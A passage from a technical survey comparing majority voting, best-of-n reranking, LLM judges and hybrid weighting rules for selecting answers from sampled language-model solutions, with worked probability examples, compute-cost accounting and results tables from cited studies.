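Voting beat best-of-n on all three open models here, although the paper's abstract describes external verification as the most reliable aid for open models. The percentages fit a test of 211 questions, which would make best-of-n's lead on Gemini only three questions. Generator strength alone doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-4o mini gained the most from best-of-n relative to voting even though it was less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a single chain of thought.

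Zheng and Kurban cite Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that, for vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning, voting beats having the model check its own answers on visual mathematics. Zheng and Kurban also show how a vote can fail when the same cue misleads several samples. In one example, the prompt states that a seed grows into a tree, but the correct answer, based on the image, is "leaf". Five of eight samples answered "seed" and three answered "leaf", so voting returned the wrong answer, as it would on Question B.

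### Where the two rules cross

Suppose a fraction *a* of a test's questions are like Question A and the rest are like Question B. With many samples, voting answers only the questions like A correctly, so its accuracy approaches *a*.

The scorer with L = 3 tends to two thirds on questions like A and nine sixteenths on questions like B. Voting is therefore ahead if

a > (2/3)a + (9/16)(1 − a).

Moving the terms in a to one side gives (43/48)a > 9/16, so a must exceed 27/43, or about 63%. Below that share, the scorer gains more correct answers on questions like B than it loses on questions like A.

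For any scorer whose accuracy tends to R_A on Question A and R_B on Question B, voting wins if

a > R_B / (1 − R_A + R_B).

| L | Reranking on Question A | Reranking on Question B | Voting wins if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 52% |
| 3 | 67% | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 68% | 75% |
| 10 | 87% | 81% | 86% |

At L = 1, the scorer is no better than picking a sample at random, but it still beats voting if at least two thirds of the questions are like B, because voting gets all of those wrong. At L = 10, voting beats the scorer only if more than 86% of the questions are like A.

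These break-even shares assume that n is large. With ten samples, the L = 3 scorer beats voting by 67% to 60% on Question A and by 56% to 29% on Question B, so voting does worse for any mix of the two. Voting catches up on Question A at about 15 samples. By 100 samples, the break-even share is already about 63%.

The table also assumes that the scorer separates correct from incorrect answers equally well on both questions. In practice, the scorer may also rate highly a mistake that many samples make. If L were 3 on Question A but 1 on Question B, voting would do better whenever a exceeded 47%. A scorer therefore helps most when its errors differ from the generator's.

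Real test sets contain many kinds of question, but the same accounting works. If voting is right on a share v of the questions, reranking is ahead when

(rescue rate) / (spoil rate) > v / (1 − v),

where the rescue rate is the share of voting's wrong answers that reranking corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of its right answers that reranking loses. At v = 50% the two rates only have to be equal. At v = 80%, the rescue rate has to be four times the spoil rate.

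This explains the reversal on the new exams. The outcome model scored about 5 points lower than voting on the AP questions and about 16 points higher on the AMC questions. AP questions made up 64% of the test. With the same score differences, voting would have won overall if they had made up more than about three quarters.

It also explains why so many scorers did worse than a vote over eight samples. With the 7B generator, voting was right on 66.2% of the questions on average, so to match it, a scorer had to rescue wrong votes at about twice the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Coverage was 74.7%, so only 8.5% of all questions had a correct sample that voting did not choose. A scorer that found the correct answer on half of these would still have done worse than voting if it spoiled more than 6.4% of the questions that voting got right.

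Voting needs few samples when the vote gap is wide. If 80% of samples are correct and the other 20% share one wrong answer, a vote over eight samples is right about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the L = 3 scorer. A scorer that would easily beat voting on Question A with eight samples falls behind it on a test made up mostly of questions like this.

A scorer could have improved on voting by far more in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. At 10,000 samples, more than half of the problems had a correct solution in the pool that the vote had missed. If voting was right on about 40% of the MATH problems, reranking would have been ahead even with a rescue rate somewhat below its spoil rate. But those few correct solutions were hard to find among thousands of wrong ones.

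Reranking had to meet a much higher standard to beat voting in OpenAI's AIME result. Voting was right on 25 of the 30 problems, so the rescue rate had to be more than five times the spoil rate. If voting over 1,000 samples would have given the same answers as voting over 64, the scorer must have rescued at least about three of the remaining five problems and spoiled very few of the 25.

A system could also choose the rule separately for each question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose among search methods in a similar way. They sorted questions into five levels by how often the generator solved them, then used the method that had worked best at each level on other questions. Without an answer key, they estimated the level from a scorer's average rating. A system could use the same procedure to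 choose voting for questions where the most common answer is probably right and reranking for the rest. But estimating each question's level took 2,048 samples, and they did not count that computation in their experiments.

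## Voting and reranking at equal computing cost

Majority voting and reranking can require very different amounts of computation, even when they choose from the same samples. Majority voting only compares final answers and, as *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out, makes no further model calls once the samples exist. A scoring model has to read every sample, and a judge that reasons before rating also has to write an assessment, which can be as long as the solution itself. Comparing voting with such a judge at equal n therefore favors the judge, because the same computation could have generated many more samples for the vote.

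### Counting the cost

If a system draws S solutions and a judge assesses each one V times,

cost = S × (cost of a solution) + S × V × (cost of an assessment).

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, simplify this for a model that judges its own solutions. The computation needed to write a text is roughly proportional to its length. If an assessment is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

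C = S(1 + λV).

For voting, V is zero and the cost is simply S.

With ten samples on Question A, the scorer with L = 3 is right 67% of the time and voting is right 60% of the time. If this scorer is a judge that writes one assessment per solution, as long as the solution, then generating and judging ten samples takes as much computing as generating 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 solutions. Voting could therefore use 20 samples, and it matches the judge's accuracy with about 15. On Question B, extra votes make the wrong answer more certain to win, so the judge is more accurate however much computing is available. If the judge instead averaged 32 assessments per solution, each twice as long as the solution, ten samples would take as much computing as 650 solutions. Averaging would probably make the judge more accurate, but a vote over 650 samples is almost always right on Question A.

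The formula leaves out the computation needed to read tokens, which can be large. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured it for a system that rewrites a solution as small steps and has language models check them. Per question, the system wrote as many tokens as 8.5 ordinary solutions. Including the tokens it read, its total was equivalent to 19 ordinary solutions.

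This system gives an answer only if its judges accept the argument. On 100 GPQA questions, it answered in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were correct. A vote over eight samples, which gave an answer only when enough samples agreed, also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.2 points in the vote's favour to 18.5 points in the system's favour, so it is unclear from this test which is better.

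### Judges that write out their reasoning

Singhi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve 128 MATH problems, and a copy of the same model, trained on assessments by GPT-4o, to judge the solutions. They set λ to 2 because the judge could write twice as many tokens per assessment as the generator could per solution. They tried up to 256 solutions with up to 32 assessments each, and returned the solution with the highest average score.

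With 32 assessments per solution, the judge matched voting using a quarter as many solutions. Once the researchers counted the assessments, however, the judge needed 8 times as much computation to match voting. (At 32 assessments, the formula gives 65/4, or about 16 times, so the lower figure probably comes from a setting with fewer assessments.)

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The judge eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8%, but used 128 times as much computation. That is about the ratio of computation between the largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 assessments each, and voting on 128 solutions. On 128 problems, a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems.

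The researchers found the same pattern with other models and tests. The multiples in this table are relative to the computation that voting needed.

| Generator and judge | Test | To match voting | Largest reported gain | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
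| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Judging needed the least extra compute with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, but some of these gains are tiny. A 2.5% gain is less than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions. The table is better evidence that voting wins at small budgets than of the exact budget at which the judge overtakes it.

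The judge helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of the five MATH levels, its accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms. This fits the equal-sample results, where reranking also did best against voting on the harder exams.

When Singhi and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to judge solutions without training it for the task, it needed up to 16 times as much computation as the trained version to reach the same accuracy. Most settings required at least 32 assessments per solution for good results, which the researchers took as a sign that single assessments are noisy. A more accurate judge would need fewer assessments, so it could use considerably less computation.

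### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

A system that uses a judge has to decide how much of its budget to spend on each task. With too few solutions, none may be correct. With too few assessments, the judge may fail to recognise a correct one. To find the best division, Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations of up to 128 solutions and 128 assessments per solution, picked the best combination at each budget, and fitted a curve. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found

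best S ∝ C^0.57 and best V ∝ C^0.39.

A budget ten times as large should therefore buy about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many assessments of each.

| Model | Exponent for solutions | Exponent for assessments | With ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7× solutions, 2.5× assessments |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6× solutions, 2.1× assessments |
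| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9× solutions, 2.7× assessments |

The total cost is roughly proportional to S × V when V is large, so the two exponents should add up to about one, and they do. The researchers recommend increasing solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as assessments, though the ratio of the exponents for Qwen is 2.3. Solutions should also grow faster than assessments for the stronger 70B model, but the exact exponents differ between models. All three fits use MATH. The researchers did not fit the rule to harder tasks such as AIME and GPQA, or to a reasoning model.

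### Models that choose among their own samples

Having a model judge its own answers can be less accurate than voting, even when judging adds little computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, sampling eight solutions per question from each model. Each model then received its eight solutions to a question in a single prompt and picked the one most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared this choice with a vote over the same eight solutions. The table also gives the average accuracy of one sample, measured on a separate set of samples.

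| Model | Test set | One sample | Model's choice from eight | Vote over the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

In most rows, the model's choice was barely better than a single sample, and for the 3B model on MATH-500 it was worse. The 1.5B model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, which is close to picking at random.

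On MATH-500, the gap between choosing and voting widened from 11.3 points at 1.5B to 17.3 at 3B. The gaps at 7B were much smaller, at 2.0 and 1.3 points, and were too small to distinguish from zero with 150 questions.

The models generated very few tokens when choosing an answer, so giving the vote an equal number of generated tokens hardly changed the results. For the 1.5B model on GSM8K, the loss was 7.7 points instead of 8.0. It rose to 9.1 points when Mirzaei also counted the tokens read, because the model had to reread all eight solutions before choosing.

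The gap narrowed mainly because larger models chose the same answer as the vote more often. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model chose a different answer on 30 questions and the 7B model on eight. When the 7B model and the vote chose different answers and exactly one was right, the model was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. To beat the vote, it would have to be right in more than half of these cases.

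These percentages come from very few questions, and another check gave the opposite result. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off some long MATH-500 solutions. On the 109 questions that every method answered, the 7B model's choice was 2.7 points more accurate than a vote using equal compute. This subset leaves out many of the harder questions, so it doesn't give a better estimate, but it makes the result at 7B less certain. Mirzaei tested only one short judging prompt, and a prompt that scores each solution separately might work better.

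Much larger models have also gained little from reading their own attempts. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 make ten attempts at each of about 1,300 office tasks, such as preparing reports and spreadsheets. Voting raised average scores only modestly, as did having each model judge its own attempts. The models chose better when they could check claims against the source files and followed a set procedure for doing so. This raised the average score over a single attempt by 4.4 points for Gemini and 4.1 for Claude. Access to the files without the procedure gave about half that gain. All the methods chose from the same attempts, so the comparison did not hold total computation equal.

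### Better judges and repeated assessments

The trained judges that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues introduced in 2024 improved with scale. Judges with 9 billion parameters chose better than judges with 2 billion, and averaging up to 32 assessments of each solution raised accuracy further. The judges also beat voting at equal numbers of solutions. On MATH, they matched the accuracy of a one-pass reward model choosing from 32 solutions while using 6.4 times fewer, or five. At 32 assessments per solution, the judge has to write 160 assessments for those five.

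*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved judging without any training. Its judge compares two attempts and rates each on a 20-point scale. Each attempt's score is the average of all 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. This produces finer scores than an ordinary judge, which returns only the most probable rating, and avoids ties. An ordinary judge gave equal ratings to 27% of the pairs tested from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

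With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the method preferred the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs with one assessment and 77.5% with 16. Repeating the assessment averages out random errors, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. A stronger judge helped more than repetition did. When Gemini based its ratings on reasoning written by GPT-5.5, a single assessment reached 80.1%.

Kwok and colleagues then used the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 92.1%. The judge assessed each pair eight times on each of three criteria, so comparing all ten pairs would take 240 assessments per task.

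A tournament can reduce the number of comparisons by concentrating on the most promising attempts. With 20 weaker attempts per task, choosing at random gave 52.6%, and comparing every pair gave 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons. The tournament with the fewest comparisons, 2,570, reached 65.8%, which is about nine tenths of the gain over random choice with a fifth of the comparisons.

These results show that better judging improves selection, but not that it beats voting with the same amount of compute. On AIME, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0%, but Kwok and colleagues compared it with a single sample and other judges, not with majority voting.

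### One-pass reward models

A reward model that outputs only a number avoids most of this computation because it writes no assessment and the hardware can process a finished solution all at once instead of one token at a time. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the computation used for 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem. The generator was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the reward model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge was Heimdall, a trained 32-billion-parameter model.

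| Step | Arithmetic operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 seconds |
| Rating them with the reward model | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.7 seconds |
| Assessing each once with the judge | 3.1 × 10^16 | – |
| Assessing each twice with the judge | – | 3,424 seconds |

The reward model added 2% to the operations and 0.1% to the time, so comparing it with voting at equal n is almost the same as comparing them at equal compute. A single round of assessments by the judge took over 50% more compute than writing the solutions.

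Reranking with the reward model added only 2% to the computation, but it did not select answers better than voting did. With 32 samples, best-of-n was right 60.8% of the time on AIME 2025, compared with 66.6% for voting. It was also less accurate on AIME 2024, at 79.1% compared with 83.4%, and about level with voting on GPQA. Montgomery and colleagues then combined the reward model's ratings with the votes. This took the same amount of extra computation and beat voting alone on all four of their test sets.

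This combination also beat votes combined with the judge's scores at budgets of up to 2.2 × 10^16 operations, about the computing needed to write 35 solutions. At larger budgets, extra solutions added little and the judge gave better results, much as in the experiments by Singhi and colleagues.

A one-pass scorer adds this little computation only if it is small compared with the generator. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, although it is much faster. In the equal-sample tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, a 72B reward model beat voting on eight samples from a 7B generator, by 68.9% to 66.2%. Rating each solution would have taken about ten times as many operations as writing it, so writing and rating eight solutions would have taken about as many as writing 90. Voting accuracy has usually levelled off well before 90 samples, so the reward model might still have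 won with equal computation, but by less than 2.7 points if the extra votes helped at all.

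## Rules that combine votes with scores

Montgomery and colleagues got better results by adding their reward model's ratings to the votes than by using the ratings to rank answers. Votes and ratings can be combined in several ways, which behave differently as the number of samples grows.

### Weighted voting

Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the samples that give an answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

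total(a) = Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a),

where sᵢ is the score of sample i. Three samples that score 0.9 each (2.7 in total) beat four that score 0.5 (2.0 in total), and a lone sample scoring 0.99 loses to both groups. If every sample gets the same score, the rule is ordinary majority voting.

Weighted voting picks the answer with the highest total score, which equals its number of votes times its mean score. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the method's accuracy converges as the number of samples grows, and that the limit depends only on the generator and the scorer.

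On Question B, the generator gives the common wrong answer 1.5 times as often as the correct one (45% to 30%), so weighted voting picks the correct answer only if its mean score is more than 1.5 times as high. If a scorer averages 0.8 on correct solutions and 0.6 on the common wrong answer, it rates the correct answer higher, but the ratio is only 1.33, so weighted voting still returns the wrong one.

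The L = 3 scorer, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, does much better. Correct solutions score three times as high as wrong ones on average, so weighted voting approaches 100% on both questions, while best-of-n levels off at 67% and 56%. On Question A, weighted voting reaches 95% with fewer than 20 samples, compared with about 80 for plain voting. On Question B, it needs about 60. Rare samples that fool the scorer do little damage because scores range from 0 to 1, so each sample adds at most one vote.

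*Inference Scaling Laws* states informally that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting if the scorer gives correct solutions higher scores on average than wrong ones. That condition is slightly too weak. Suppose the scorer on Question A averages 0.6 on correct solutions, 1.0 on the most common wrong answer and 0.1 on the other two. Wrong solutions then average about 0.48, less than correct ones, but the most common wrong answer still wins, with a weighted total of 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25 against 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the correct answer. For the correct answer to win, its vote share times its average score must be higher than that of each rival. In the paper's own experiments, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting.

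The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Mean scores of 0.8 and 0.5 have a ratio of 1.6, which is enough for the correct answer to win Question B. If the scorer added one point to every rating, the ratio would fall to 1.2 and the correct answer would lose. Best-of-n would still make the same choices.

Combining votes with scores may not help if the scorer is good enough. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighted voting over their process reward model alone.

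### The best weights

Weighting each vote by its raw score is arbitrary. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights that make the chosen answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose that m different answers are possible and that one of them, a, is the true one. Every sample that ends in a is then correct and every other sample is wrong. Let q be the probability that the generator is right, and assume it divides the remaining probability equally among the m − 1 wrong answers. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the probabilities that the scorer gives score s to a correct and to a wrong solution. The probability of the observed samples and scores is a product with one factor per sample:

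- q · f₁(s) if the sample agrees with a
- (1 − q)/(m − 1) · f₀(s) if it disagrees

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If every sample counted as wrong, the sum would be the same whichever answer was being considered, so it can serve as a baseline. Each sample that agrees with a then changes the sum by

w(s) = log[f₁(s)/f₀(s)] + log[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)].

The best rule sums these weights for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The first term of each weight is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the score indicates a correct solution. The second term measures how reliable the generator is on this question.

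For the L = 3 scorer, the first term is log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 for an accepted sample and log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 for a rejected one. On Question A, with q = 0.4 and four answers, the second term is log 2 = 0.69. An accepted sample therefore gets a weight of 1.79 and a rejected one −1.25.

The negative weight means a rejected sample counts against its own answer. Suppose one answer has five votes, of which the scorer accepted two, and another has two votes, both accepted. Plain voting picks the first answer, and counting acceptances gives a tie. The best weights give the first answer a total of −0.17 and the second 3.58. The scorer normally rejects 10% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones, so three rejections out of five are much more likely if the first answer is wrong.

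A sample with a low score should not always get a negative weight. If the generator were right 90% of the time on a question with four possible answers, the second term would be 3.30, and even a rejected sample would get a weight of 1.35.

If the scorer is useless, f₁ and f₀ are equal and every sample gets the same weight. Majority voting is then the best rule, provided the generator gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves a similar result for votes among several models. The best weight for each model depends on its accuracy, and equal weights are best if all the models are equally accurate.

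The derivation makes strong assumptions. Before seeing the samples, every answer must be equally likely to be true. Given the true answer, the samples must be independent of one another, and each score may depend only on its own sample. Real scorers can break the last assumption by overrating a particular mistake every time it appears. The formula would treat ten such ratings as ten separate pieces of evidence, although they reflect a single error.

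Question B violates the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely, because one wrong answer takes 45% of the samples. The proof that no other rule does better therefore does not apply, but the weights can still work. With ten possible answers, the L = 3 scorer gives an average weight of about 2.1 to correct samples and 0.3 to samples with the common wrong answer, a ratio of nearly 7, which is far above the required 1.5.

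### Calibrated weights in practice

Nobody knows f₁, f₀ or q for a new question. Kuang and colleagues therefore estimated a weighting curve from questions with known answers. Their most successful version was

w(s) = logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = log[s/(1 − s)].

Scores above b get positive weights and scores below it get negative ones. With b = 0.3, a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 2.23 and a score of 0.1 gets −1.35. The researchers chose b separately for each pair of generator and scorer, by trying many values and keeping the most accurate.

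The experiments covered all 35 pairs of five generators and seven process reward models. On problems from the MATH training set, they used 1,000 questions to choose b and drew 32 samples per question. On MATH-500, they used 100 questions and drew 112 samples. Averaged over all pairs, the calibrated vote overtook plain weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation on MATH (about 12 samples instead of 32) and 21.3% on MATH-500 (about 24 instead of 112).

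The differences in accuracy are smaller than these savings suggest, because weighted voting improves so slowly at this point that it needs many more samples for even a small gain. The table gives accuracy on MATH with 32 samples, averaged over the five generators.

| Scorer | Best-of-n | Voting | Weighted voting | Calibrated voting | Best weights, fitted with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
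| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

(Voting ignores the scorer, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The Skywork results probably come from partly different samples.)

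Calibrated weighted voting scored 0.2 to 3.2 points higher than plain weighted voting. Calibration helped least with the weakest scorer, where best-of-n did worse than voting and the calibrated vote did only half a point better. With the second and fifth scorers, weighting votes by raw scores led to worse choices than best-of-n, which uses the scores alone, but calibrating the weights made up the difference.

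A simpler version of the curve, w(s) = s − b, fairly tests negative weights because the search also allowed negative values of b, which would have made every weight positive. The best b was positive for every generator, so any score below b gave a negative weight.

The results in the last column can't be achieved in practice, because they use each question's answer to fit that question's weights. The ideal curve varied widely between questions, and the researchers could not train a model to predict it. Their estimates of q were also off by more than 0.2 on average for most scorers. This may be why a direct estimate of the full formula did worse than the simple curve with one adjustable number.

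Calibration partly carried over to other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering fields from law to physics, Kuang and colleagues chose b on one subject and applied it to the others. The calibrated vote over 16 samples averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for weighted voting, 57.0% for best-of-n and 54.4% for plain voting.

### Voting among the top-ranked samples

Another way to combine the two signals is to rank the samples by score and take a plain vote among the top few. Cobbe and colleagues tried this in 2021. With 100 samples per problem, they got the best results from a vote among the top three to five. With 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30.

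A vote among the five highest-scoring samples protects well against rare fooling samples. On Question A with 1% fooling samples, best-of-100 is right only 37% of the time. Fooling samples can win the top-five vote only if the batch contains at least three of them. A batch of 100 contains two or fewer about 92% of the time, so the vote's accuracy is at least 92%.

If a fixed share of the samples, those with the highest scores, votes, then as the batch grows the rule converges to the most common answer in that top-scoring share of the generator's output. The share must be large enough for correct samples to outnumber the fooling samples. The top 30 of 3,200 is just under 1%, so if 1% of samples fool the scorer, they would usually fill all 30 places. The top 5% would be 160 samples, of which about 32 would be fooling samples, and the correct answer would win easily. A share that is too large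 includes too many ordinary mistakes, and if every sample votes, the rule is plain majority voting.

With the same flaw, a vote among the top quarter would almost always be right, compared with 96% of the time for Sriraman and Block's random pick from that quarter.

### Majority of the bests

Best-of-n can be unreliable even when the correct answer is its most likely output, as with the L = 3 scorer on Question A. Running it many times and taking a vote among the winners would almost always select the correct answer, but this would require many separate batches of samples.

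*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that gets a similar effect from one batch of samples. The rule draws thousands of small groups of m samples from the N already generated, allowing repeats, and picks the highest-scoring sample in each group. It then returns the most common answer among these winners. This resampling, called bootstrapping, needs no further calls to the generator or the scorer.

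It is not even necessary to draw the groups. If the samples are ranked from lowest (k = 1) to highest (k = N), sample k wins a random group with probability

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m,

because every member of the group must rank no higher than k, and at least one must be k itself. The rule is therefore a weighted vote in which the weights depend only on rank. With N = 100 and m = 10, the top sample gets 9.6% of the total weight, the top ten get 65% between them, and the bottom half gets 0.1%.

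The group size, m, controls how much the scores influence the choice. With m = 1, the rule is majority voting. With m = N, the highest-scoring sample appears in about 63% of groups and wins every group it appears in, so the rule is the same as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that if m grows with N but more slowly, the result approaches a vote over independent runs of best-of-m. In their tests, setting m to the square root of N worked about as well as a more elaborate procedure that chose m separately for each question.

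The rule mostly delays overoptimisation rather than preventing it. With 100 samples on Question A and a 1% flaw, fooling samples need seven places to win and almost never get them, so accuracy is above 99.9%. But as m grows, best-of-m starts to favour fooling samples. If they all give the same answer, this happens at m = 69, so when m is the square root of N, the rule fails once N reaches about 4,800.

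The experiments covered 30 combinations of three generators, two reward models and five sets of 500 questions, with 128 samples per question. The version that chose m automatically matched or beat best-of-n in 25 combinations and beat majority voting in all 30. This table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and GRM, a three-billion-parameter reward model, as the scorer.

| Test set | Best-of-n | Voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the bests |
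|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Weighted voting performed very poorly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It did even worse with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, scoring 36.4% compared with 75.8% for plain voting. One possible cause is negative ratings, since each extra vote with a negative rating lowers an answer's total. Rank-based weights avoid this problem because they ignore the size of the ratings.

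With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, weighted voting did not collapse on any test set and was more accurate than majority of the bests in five of 15 combinations. Some of the advantage of majority of the bests therefore comes from handling badly scaled ratings.

### Dropping rare answers first

Best-of-Majority uses votes and scores in the opposite order from top-ranked voting. It first discards every answer whose share of the votes is below a threshold α, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. With many samples, it converges to the highest-scoring answer among those the generator gives with probability above α. Vote share doesn't affect the choice among the remaining answers, so on Question B the correct answer needs only a higher score than the common mistake, not one 1.5 times as high.

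Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, argue that a scorer is least trustworthy on replies that the generator rarely writes, because such replies are also rare in the scorer's training data. For a single returned answer, and leaving out constant factors, they proved that

shortfall ≤ ε* + √(ε²/p) + e^(−pN/32)/p.

Here p is the probability of the correct answer, ε* is the scorer's error on that answer, and ε² is its mean squared error on ordinary samples. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows, so the guarantee never gets worse with more samples, unlike the one for best-of-n. Di and colleagues also proved that no rule can have a better guarantee, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

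The guarantee requires setting α to three quarters of p, but nobody knows p in advance. If α is too high, the rule discards the correct answer. For example, the −√3 that Lightman and colleagues' scorer found had only about 0.1% of the votes, so a threshold of 0.5% would have removed it. If α is too low, the rule keeps too many rare answers, and at α = 0 it becomes best-of-n.

The same paper proves that weighted voting can fail even when every score is exactly right. The proof uses an answer that deserves half credit. Suppose 10% of samples give the best answer, worth 1, 40% give an answer worth 0.5, and 50% give an answer worth 0. Weighted voting gives the best answer a total of 0.10 and the half-credit answer 0.20, so it returns the half-credit answer however many samples are drawn. Best-of-n would return the best answer as soon as it appeared among the samples.

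This example matters less for mathematics problems with a single right answer. If correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, weighted voting succeeds with just one correct sample. It can fail only if wrong answers also get positive weight, as they do when the weight is e^s instead of s. A wrong answer then wins if it is more than about 2.7 times as common as the correct one.

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority with Qwen3-4B as the generator and AceMath-7B-RM as the scorer. They scored each answer by the average rating of the samples that gave it. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem, best-of-n was right 83.6% of the time and voting 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4% depending on α, which ranges from two problems worse than voting to five better. On the AIME 2024 problems, best-of-n tended to become less accurate as the number of samples rose from 100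 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority did not decline significantly, and it beat both other rules with 200 or more samples.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes frequency here as a stabiliser against a flawed reward. Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, use agreement for a related purpose when sampling from four models. Their method repeatedly compares one new sample from each model and adds one of them to a pool, choosing partly by the reward model's rating and partly by agreement with answers already in the pool. At the end, it returns the highest-rated sample in the pool. With 256 samples, the method averaged 58.1% over five test sets, compared with 56.4% for best-of-n on the best single model. Accuracy still fell at large n on some test sets, though by less than with ordinary best-of-n.

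### Weights from the generator's own confidence

All these rules need a scorer. The generator's own token probabilities could supply the weights instead with almost no extra computation, because the software has already calculated them. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022 with little success, but they used only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. For a solution of T tokens and a vocabulary of V,

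self-certainty = −(1/(TV)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j)),

where pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t. The value is zero if the generator considers every token equally likely, and it rises as more of them become nearly impossible. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

On a set of recent mathematics problems, most of the other confidence measures tested favoured long solutions, but self-certainty did not. It was also the only measure whose choices kept improving as the number of samples rose to 64. Choosing the sample with the highest self-certainty was still less accurate than voting. With 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, this method scored 56.7% and voting scored 63.4%.

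Kang and colleagues therefore turned confidence into votes, using a method based on the Borda count, an election rule in which voters rank the candidates. The sample with rank r out of N gets

(N − r + 1)^p votes,

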